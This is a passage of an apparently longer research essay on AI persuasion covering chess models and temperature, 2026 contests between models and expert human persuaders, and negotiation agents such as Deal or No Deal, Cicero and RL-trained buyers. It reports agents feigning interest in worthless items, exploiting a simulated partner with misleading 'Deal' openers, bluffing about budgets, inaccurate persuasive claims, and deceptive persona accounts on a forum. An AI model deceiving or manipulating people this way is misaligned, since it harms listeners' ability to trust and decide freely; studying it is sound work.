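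Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with chess. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games people played on Lichess, a public chess site, between January and October 2023. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games were written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

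The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player 500 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The models' ratings come from games against a chess program, which the researchers had rated through games with other programs, so the ratings measure the models' advantage over people only indirectly.

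The models surpassed the players only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program chooses among the model's predictions. In the usual form, a temperature of τ changes the probabilities to

$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches 0, the program almost always picks the most probable option. The successful chess models played at τ = 0.001.

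Suppose two players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time, and the rest of the time one makes blunder A and the other blunder B. A model that learns equally from both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At temperature τ = 1, the model plays as well as either player, but near τ = 0 it plays the best move almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all the experts contribute equally, a model at τ = 1 can't outperform the best of them, for the same reason that imitation alone can't exceed 12 points in the toy example. They also show that a model outperforms the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable answer. This works when a single expert usually answers correctly but sometimes answers at random. It also works when each expert in a group is right in one area and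 guesses at random in the others, provided the test covers at least two of the areas.

The proofs assume unlimited data, a learner that can fit any distribution, and experts who all face the same range of situations. Chess players don't satisfy the last assumption, because most games are unique after about 15 moves. The researchers argue that the model compensates by representing similar positions in similar ways.

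Lower temperature helped most at a few crucial moments. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, reducing the temperature from τ = 1 to its lowest value raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that averaging removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes them. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied least in the games of players rated up to 1500. That supports the explanation, but with only three groups of players it remains a hypothesis.

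Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, so the benefit isn't limited to chess. Abreu and colleagues later found a much larger effect with their invented facts. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The correct answer can be the most common one with only about 20 votes out of 100, because the wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives. However, if most people share a misconception, the most common answer will be wrong.

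Averaging could improve persuasion by removing slips that different people make at different moments. Suppose a fundraiser has a 5% chance of spoiling the conversation with each message, perhaps by snapping at the listener or getting the charity's name wrong. About 40% of ten-message conversations would then be spoiled. If an unspoiled conversation has an effect of 10 points and a spoiled one has none, the fundraiser averages 6 points. A model that learned from many such fundraisers and always chose the most common continuation might average close to 10 without using any new tactic.

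The same method fails when the best choice is rare. In the earlier fundraising example, the vaccine opening raised twice as much per letter as the story about one child, but few letters used it.

| Letters | Share with the vaccine opening | Money per letter (child opening = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own letters | 10% | 1.1 |
| Model at τ = 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Model near τ = 0 | 0% | 1.0 |

Lowering the temperature eliminates the better opening. The most common thing to say is often not the most persuasive, partly because listeners may already have heard it many times. The best approach also depends on the listener, so one that works in most conversations may be wrong for a particular one. Averaging can make a model more reliable than the people it learned from, but it can't find an unusual argument that works better. Zhang and colleagues describe their own result as "just denoising of errors"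 rather than evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Having an ability and showing it

Both sets of experiments show a difference between what a model has learned and what it does by default. The chess model trained on players rated up to 1000 surpassed them at one temperature but not at another, even though its parameters were the same. Like Yudkowsky's actress, who performs the mistakes her part calls for, a model continuing an angry exchange under a news story will tend to write more anger, even if it could write a calm reply that would be more likely to change the other person's mind.

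A test in which a model only continues text can therefore underestimate how persuasive the model could be. The gap may be especially large for persuasion, because predicting a listener's response is a different skill from writing the message that gets the best response. With best-of-k selection, the model could use its predictions to persuade by writing k candidate messages, predicting the listener's reply to each, and choosing the message with the best predicted reply.

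In the toy example, one message in ten is as good as a strong persuader's. If the model writes 12 candidates, there is a 72% chance that at least one is that good. If it could always pick the best candidate by predicting listeners' replies, its average effect would rise from 3.9 to about 10 points without further training. If those predictions were no better than chance, the effect would stay at 3.9.

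## What contests between AI and expert persuaders show

Until 2026, most researchers compared language models with ordinary people, and the models usually did about as well or somewhat better. In Anthropic's 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus roughly matched amateur writers. OpenAI took posts from the forum Change My View and had raters score replies by its models and by forum users. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025), a model's reply beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time. The raters had not written the posts, so their scores measure how persuasive a reply looked, not whether it changed the poster's mind.

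Other studies used live conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated US political questions with GPT-4 or with each other. GPT-4 did about as well as human opponents when it knew nothing about the listener, and better than them when it knew the listener's age, politics and other basic facts. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without these facts was not statistically significant, so the facts may not explain the better result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), listeners took a quiz while a partner argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Listeners earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for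 winning listeners over. Listeners chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead over people.

Few of these human persuaders had any training. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg and Ibrahim compared GPT-4's political messages with those of persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' and were more persuasive on some issues. But these were single messages, and an expert's advantage might lie in responding to what a listener says. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference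 in persuasiveness between models and people.

### Paid and prepared opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models could beat experts in live text chat. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes and six exchanges. In the fourth, the persuaders asked listeners to donate to charity.

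The AI persuaders were six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the policy conversations, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the group's 2025 experiments.

All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

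| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice and about 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
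| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They had also chosen the ten proposals by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. Selection and training helped, since the debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than the random laypeople's. But the models' effect was about 12.9 points, and the gap between them and the debaters was larger than the gap between the debaters and the laypeople. These figures pool the three policy experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the models' effect was 6.0 points larger than the debaters'.

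The models were also better at winning over opponents. Among listeners who had initially disagreed with the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups. The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was only 1.6 points larger among listeners who knew little about the issue than among those who knew a lot.

No individual clearly matched the AI either. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any one person, after adjustment towards the group average, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models' average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if every person had been as persuasive as the AI.

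The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would beat the AI. This estimate assumes that persuasive skill within a group follows a bell curve. People with very rare talent might not fit that curve, and a group of a few hundred is unlikely to include many of them.

### Donations and lasting effects

Listeners may rate a proposal more highly just to be polite, so the donation experiment tested whether the AI's lead extended to behaviour. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade listeners to donate to the same charity from their £1 bonuses. The researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

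The model raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a control conversation, while the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The difference was 14.7p, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The model persuaded more people to donate, and its donors gave more. Listeners rated the model higher than the canvassers on empathy and on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, such as helping a donor plan how to give. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything higher.

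Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. Appco UK's own figures support the objection. Its donors had given Save the Children an average of about £36 each, presumably from their own money rather than from a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that the AI's lead isn't limited to opinion scales, but it provides little evidence about larger gifts.

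In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners to answer the questions again, and 2,782 from the policy experiments did so, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than theirs. Listeners who had only been inattentive or polite would probably show no effect months later, so at least some of the original change seems to have been real.

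The donation experiment found no detectable lasting advantage for the AI. When listeners received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 came. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and what the AI would have written in place of any of their messages.

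After coaching, the debaters knew how the AI won but could not do the same thing nearly as fast. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that a fact-checker could test, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

When the researchers instead restricted the AI to responses about as long and as fast as a debater's, it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so a small lead for either side remains possible. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points.

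| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Exchanges per conversation | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | About 37 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | About 12 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | Between 4 and 5 |

Multiplying words per message by the number of exchanges gives a rough total of 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI, 350 for the restricted AI and 280 for the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI wrote nearly seven times as much as the debaters. The restricted AI wrote about a quarter more than the debaters because listeners stayed for more exchanges, so the two were matched on words per message but not per conversation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. If that was a 54% increase, they had started from about 3.

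### Why more text persuades more

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, and specifically to the number of factual claims the text can contain. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was restricted, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it had understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. The restricted AI also seemed more human.

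Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On this scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount to the effect. The fit was just as close among the human groups alone. In a model that included both, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

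The claims did not have to be true to persuade listeners. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in the effect, less than the total number of claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A debater who says only what she knows to be true therefore gives up some claims that a less careful model would make.

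This evidence is weaker than the 89% suggests. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so something else that changes with them could account for part of the effect. The number of claims alone also explains the restricted AI's result poorly. Roughly tripling the claims, from 12 to 37, came with a gain of 4.2 points. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so at the same rate it should have beaten them by between 3 and 4 points. It tied with them, and the interval for that comparison rules out a lead of more than 1.6 points.

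One explanation is that each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, perhaps because they chose claims that answered the listener's doubts. Another is that the restriction harmed the AI in some way besides reducing the number of claims it made, for example by leaving it no room to explain them. Among people and models that made the same number of claims, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive, but the interval from −0.1 to 3.0 just includes zero. Without the restricted AI, models were an estimated 0.9 points more persuasive, again too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

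Liu and colleagues found a different possible cause in the conversations from their quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than people did, and their use correlated with greater success. Such words could not have caused the AI's lead in the 2026 experiments, where the models used fewer of them than the human persuaders did. Throughput could also have contributed to Claude's success in the quiz, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14.

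Studies in which the models didn't write more than people generally found no clear lead for the models. In Anthropic's study, both sides wrote about 250 words. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It wrote less than its human opponents and, without personal information, did about as well as they did. OpenAI's forum test fits this pattern less well because its models scored well in single replies, but raters judged the replies, and nobody measured whether they changed opinions. All of these studies used older models, so their results may partly reflect weaker models rather than shorter messages.

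### Total effect and skill per word

The 2026 experiments refute the claim that training on human text keeps a model's total effect in a conversation near the human level, at least in text chat. The models exceeded the average limit, moving opinions nearly three times as far as random laypeople did. They also exceeded the best-human limit, since no participant came close to them, including world champions who had weeks to prepare.

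The results are still compatible with a model that writes no better, word for word, than skilled people. People can write a 294-word message packed with statistics, just as the charity's staff could write their letter in two weeks. But they can't write one in under a second after every objection, for as long as the listener keeps replying.

Throughput is a real capability. A model's speed comes from computer hardware and its supply of facts comes largely from pretraining, so it could gain this advantage even if its training text contained no information about whether any argument had ever persuaded anyone.

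The tie at human length is consistent with a limit on skill per word at about the level of trained experts, but it doesn't establish one. The researchers imposed the length by prompt, and the models followed the instruction only loosely. To correct for this, they reset the requested length each day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 61 halfway through, the prompt would specify 41 words from then on. This method brings the model's average close to the debaters' but doesn't make the model any better at writing short messages. Developers usually train models to give full answers to users' questions. A model trained on the results of 50-word messages might learn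 which single fact to give a particular listener and what to leave out, and might then be more persuasive than the debaters at the same length.

Other features of the comparison favoured the AI. It wrote more words over the whole conversation and made more claims. The chat platform also slowed people down by preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply, which an ordinary messaging app allows. Nobody ran the reverse of the restricted-AI test by giving debaters enough time to write 300 words for every message. If those debaters had matched the unrestricted AI, that would have been stronger evidence that speed explained the difference.

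*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that making models larger added less and less to the persuasive effect of single messages of about 200 words, as one would expect if skill per word levelled off. However, according to the paper, larger models may have abilities that such short messages can't show, and the most capable commercial models in the study had probably received no training aimed at persuasion.

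The 2026 experiments can't show whether imitation alone would have been enough, because every model in them had also gone through post-training. Much of a model's ability to follow an instruction such as "persuade by giving information", and to do so helpfully over six exchanges, comes from that later training. The researchers also used a prompt that had proved effective in earlier experiments, so the models benefited from evidence about what persuades people. Isolating the effect of imitation would require testing a model that had only been pretrained, which would be difficult because such models don't reliably hold a conversation. The experiments also offer no evidence about the tactic limit, because giving people facts is an old way to persuade them.

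### How far the results reach

All the persuaders in these experiments communicated with strangers by text. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so they may have been less skilled at persuading in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the people they tested. Friends, or doctors writing to their own patients, have a relationship with the listener that a chatbot lacks. The listeners had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and people who would avoid such a conversation may respond differently.

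Repeated contact may reduce a model's lead over human persuaders. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for a wrong answer. After listeners had confidently rejected one such attempt, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer did not change how often they followed that person's later advice. A persuader who always argues honestly might not lose influence this way.

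Linch accepts that models beat experts in the laboratory but guesses that their overall persuasive ability is still between that of the median person and the median professional. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing ideologies, none of which the experiments tested. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far. That is reasonable evidence about influence in practice but poor evidence about what models could do, since perhaps few organisations have tried to use them this way yet.

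Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also accepts the laboratory results and argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. On those figures, a campaign gains much less from AI than the gap in persuasive effect would suggest.

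One test outside the laboratory points the other way. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on Change My View itself, where the accounts seem to have ranked at about the 98th percentile of users in how often they changed minds. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, so their success partly reflects deception. But the forum's users had not signed up for a study and were not paid to award deltas.

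One group of researchers ran all four 2026 experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable. The group has published the data and code behind its results but withholds nearly all the transcripts, partly to protect personal information and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

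## Negotiation agents that learned to feign interest

The 2026 contests did not show what imitation achieves alone. A much smaller, earlier experiment had separated it from outcome training. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained a negotiating program to imitate people, then optimised the same program to win points, and had each version bargain with people.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

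In their game, two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player knows only what the objects are worth to them. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, and at least one kind of object has value for both, so they can't both score 10. The players chat until one marks the deal as done. Each then enters the division they think they agreed on, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, which scores zero too.

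Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between online workers, who earned $0.15 for each one, plus $0.05 for a maximum score. A typical conversation had six or seven turns of about eight words. The workers agreed on a division 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The imitation agent learned only from these conversations, with no pretraining on other text. It was a recurrent neural network, an older and far smaller kind of model than the ones in the 2026 contests. Given one player's values, it learned to predict each word of a conversation and then the final division. Because it predicted both players' words, it could later simulate a partner.

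The agent wrote fluent English, largely by repeating its training data, which contained 76% of its messages in practice games word for word. It negotiated poorly because it compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in the same position reply "deal", while the other 70 each make a counteroffer in their own words. "Deal" is then the most probable single message, even though most people would have kept bargaining. The agents chose words at a temperature of 0.5, which favours probable wordings, so this effect may partly explain why the imitation agent compromised so readily.

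### Training on the score

Lewis and colleagues tried two kinds of outcome training. For RL, they made two copies of the imitation agent, which bargained with each other in 4,086 conversations. Training changed one copy and left its partner frozen. For each token that the learning copy had written, at position t in a conversation of T tokens, the credit was

$$R_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where r is the agent's score in that conversation, μ is its average score so far, and γ is 0.95. If the agent has been averaging 5 points and now scores 8, its last token receives a credit of 3, and a token 20 places earlier receives about 1.1. Tokens with positive credit become more likely, and tokens with negative credit less likely.

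The other method, called rollouts, is best-of-k selection that scores replies using simulated endings instead of a reward model. For each of 10 candidate replies, the agent simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides, and calculates the points it would get. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

For example, suppose the agent can accept an offer worth 5 points or demand a division worth 8, and it simulates each choice five times. Accepting always yields 5 points. When the agent demands more, the partner gives in four times and the talks fail once, which scores zero. The demand averages 6.4 points, so the agent sends it.

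### Results against people

The agent that combined outcome-based RL with rollouts beat the imitation agent by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal with it 94.4% of the time, but human partners were less willing to compromise.

| Agent | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Conversations ending in a deal | Agent's score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
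| RL | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |
| Two people, for comparison | 6.0 | 6.0 | 80.1% | About 7.5 |

The 7.5 in the last row assumes that the average of 6.0 counts failed talks as zero, as the agents' averages do.

Only the agent with both methods outscored the people it bargained with. It earned no more than the imitation agent, which averaged 4.7 points. It came out ahead because its partners averaged only 4.2, compared with 5.8 for people who faced the imitation agent. Both sides scored below the 6.0 that people averaged when bargaining with each other. When the agent reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points, slightly more than people get in their deals with each other. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of its conversations, and it would have needed 75% to match people's overall average.

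The agent that used only rollouts earned the most, and the one that used only RL earned the least. The published averages have no margins of error, so the smaller gaps, including the winning agent's lead of 0.4 points, may be due to chance. The pattern in completed deals is more convincing because the agent's share rises at each step from imitation to RL to rollouts to the last two combined.

These agents didn't break the average limit, since none did as well overall as ordinary people do with each other. The imitation agent also started well below the people it copied, so a better imitator would already have had some of the skill that outcome training added.

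### Asking for worthless books

The most discussed finding is about how the agents bargained. In one conversation that Lewis and colleagues print, an agent that used both RL and rollouts negotiated with a human over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at nothing. The human valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent first offered the partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books it had no use for. The partner refused. The agent then said it needed the hats and the partner could have the rest, and the partner accepted.

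| Division | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| First offer: the agent takes the books and hats | 10 | 2 |
| Second offer: the agent takes only the hats | 10 | 6 |
| A possible alternative: each takes one hat, and the partner takes the rest | 5 | 8 |

Giving up the books tripled the partner's points without reducing the agent's. After an offer worth 2 points, one worth 6 may have looked generous enough that the partner didn't hold out for a hat. The partner hadn't been fully honest either, and had refused the first offer by claiming that the ball was worth nothing to them.

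An imitation agent would seldom bargain like this. According to Lewis and colleagues, the people in their data were generally honest, so a model that matches the data gives a deceptive message a low probability, even if the message would earn a high score. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people in the agent's position ask only for the hats and average 7 points, while the other 5 ask for the books too and average 9. A perfect imitator would ask for the books 5% of the time, whatever that earned. RL compares each result with the average score of 7.1, so asking for the books earns a credit of +1.9, before discounting, and asking only for the hats earns −0.1. Each round of training makes the request for the books more common. Rollouts can have the same effect without any training. If 5% of drafts ask for the books, at least one of ten candidates will do so 40% of the time, and that candidate will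 tend to score higher in the simulated endings.

Lewis and colleagues say they found numerous cases in which their models feigned interest in something worthless and later conceded it. Facebook, which ran the experiment, stressed in its announcement, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, that nobody had programmed this behaviour, and described it as a tactic "that people use regularly". Outcome training had therefore made the agents use a tactic that was seldom in their examples but not new. This is evidence against expecting a model to use each tactic only as often as people do, but not against the tactic limit, because car buyers and diplomats knew this tactic long before 2017.

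Even the narrower claim would be stronger if the paper reported how often people, the imitation agent and the trained agents each asked for worthless objects in comparable positions. A simpler explanation than deceit is that an agent that opens by demanding as much as possible will ask for worthless objects along with valuable ones, because including them loses it no points. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a skill that requires guessing what the other side believes, but a reward for points would favour the same opening whether or not the agent represented anyone's beliefs. "Feigned interest" is therefore best read as describing the offer's effect on the partner.

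### Why people walked away

After training against a simulated partner, the agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation agent than on people. Suppose the simulated partner has a 30% chance of giving in each time, however often it has refused. Making the demand six times then succeeds 88% of the time. A person may instead get annoyed and walk away. Lewis and colleagues found that people often preferred no deal, and zero points, to giving in to a stubborn opponent. In the earlier example, the demand worth 6.4 points in simulation would be worth only 4 if half of the agent's human partners walked away.

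The agent that used both methods also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other player rarely kept bargaining. These words made the simulated partner more likely to accept an offer, and the agent had probably learned this. Real partners found the habit frustrating. This is an example of a general problem with optimising for an imperfect reward, and persuaders trained on simulated listeners could acquire similar habits.

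When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the agents' language drifted away from human English. Two agents that learn together can score just as well in any code they both understand, so training on the score alone doesn't keep them writing English. The researchers therefore froze one agent and gave the other an update on the human conversations after every four RL updates.

With these precautions, RL changed the agent's language only slightly. Its perplexity on human messages was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitation agent. Rollouts changed its choices more. The researchers ranked 2,083 real messages by how strongly each agent favoured them at a given point in a conversation. The message that the person had sent ranked, on average, about 520th for the imitation and RL agents, but about 850th for the agents with rollouts. Lewis and colleagues note that the difference may reflect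 different decisions about what to say, rather than worse English.

A later experiment with the same game had neither problem to the same degree. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 through self-play, which is practice against copies of itself. In each of up to ten rounds, the copies played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations with above-average scores. Both sides learned, and the model still wrote English that people could understand, although its conversations became shorter and its vocabulary smaller. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for serious drift, or that a better language model resists it.

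Against people, the model's average score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 points. Almost all of the gain came from reaching more deals, which it did in 13.3% of games before training and 76.5% afterwards. In games that ended in a deal, its scores didn't improve with training. The model had learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing objects, but its offers and arguments were no better than before. Only 49% of its games ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

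After training on a score, the model also misstated its values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement in 6% of messages, down from 27%. So such training doesn't necessarily teach a model to lie. But this check wouldn't have caught the request for worthless books, because it didn't misstate their value to the agent.

### Cicero's moves and Cicero's messages

Negotiation in the board game Diplomacy is much richer. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, talk privately and then submit their moves at the same time. They need allies to gain territory, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent built at Meta (formerly Facebook) that scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

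Cicero uses planning and RL to choose its moves, infers the other players' intentions from their messages, and has a language model write messages that fit its plan. Because it chooses moves separately from writing messages, we can ask which of the two won it games.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied this in 24 games between Cicero and people. Cicero won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their intended moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's from its records. A suggestion counted as successful if the other player had not planned the move but then made it. Cicero and the human players made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People acted on 21.1% of the suggestions from other people, but only 10.9% of Cicero's.

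Cicero's wording may not be the only reason for the gap. The players knew that a computer was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players it controlled. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet an automatic check found broken promises in about 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.2–1.5% of the messages people sent. The same messages might have worked better if players had thought a person sent them.

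Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, four copies were silent and the other three sent either their normal messages, only the messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message was worth 0.2 more territories than random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more. This test may understate how useful talking is against people, who might turn on a player that writes nonsense. Still, both sets of games suggest that Cicero won because it made better moves than people, a skill RL had improved, and that its messages were less persuasive than a human player's.

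### Language models that haggle

In 2026, several groups applied RL to language models that already wrote well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make the boldest claim about talk. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to buy products from a copy of itself. The buyer had a secret budget B, the seller had a secret cost C, and the reward for a deal at price P was

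$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

If the buyer has a budget of $50 and the seller has a cost of $30, the buyer earns 0.75 points for a price of $35. The buyer earns nothing if the two fail to agree, and loses a full point for offering more than the budget. Software prevented the seller from going below its cost.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases. It first learned to open with very low offers, and then went so low that talks often collapsed. Next it raised its opening offers, and more talks ended in a deal. Finally it lowered them again, but about 90% of the talks where a deal was possible still ended in one, and the talks lasted longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the buyer had developed "advanced persuasion". On products it had not seen, its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

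In one example, the buyer had $56 to spend on an item listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and then jumped to $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, claimed that it could go no higher even though it had another $26, and bought the item for $30. This bluff is common in haggling, but the buyer used it without having been shown any examples of haggling.

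Most of the visible change in that example is in the offers. The buyer's messages may have kept the seller talking, but its gradually rising offers may have done so too, and the training curves can't separate the two effects. A direct test would keep the trained buyer's offers and replace its messages with bland ones. If the seller still agreed to $30, the gain would have come from the offers. The rise in reward is good evidence that the buyer learned to bargain better, but until someone runs such a test, it is only weak evidence that the buyer became more persuasive.

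Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give some reason to attribute negotiating success to the offers. In their simulator, a binding offer is a separate action from a message, so software can track who offered what and when. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful strategy was to open far from one's own limit, concede gradually and wait. Models that did this captured more of the available gain and closed more deals. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures when buying. Across the five models, differences in offers and patience were correlated with large differences in results, though this doesn't establish that they caused them.

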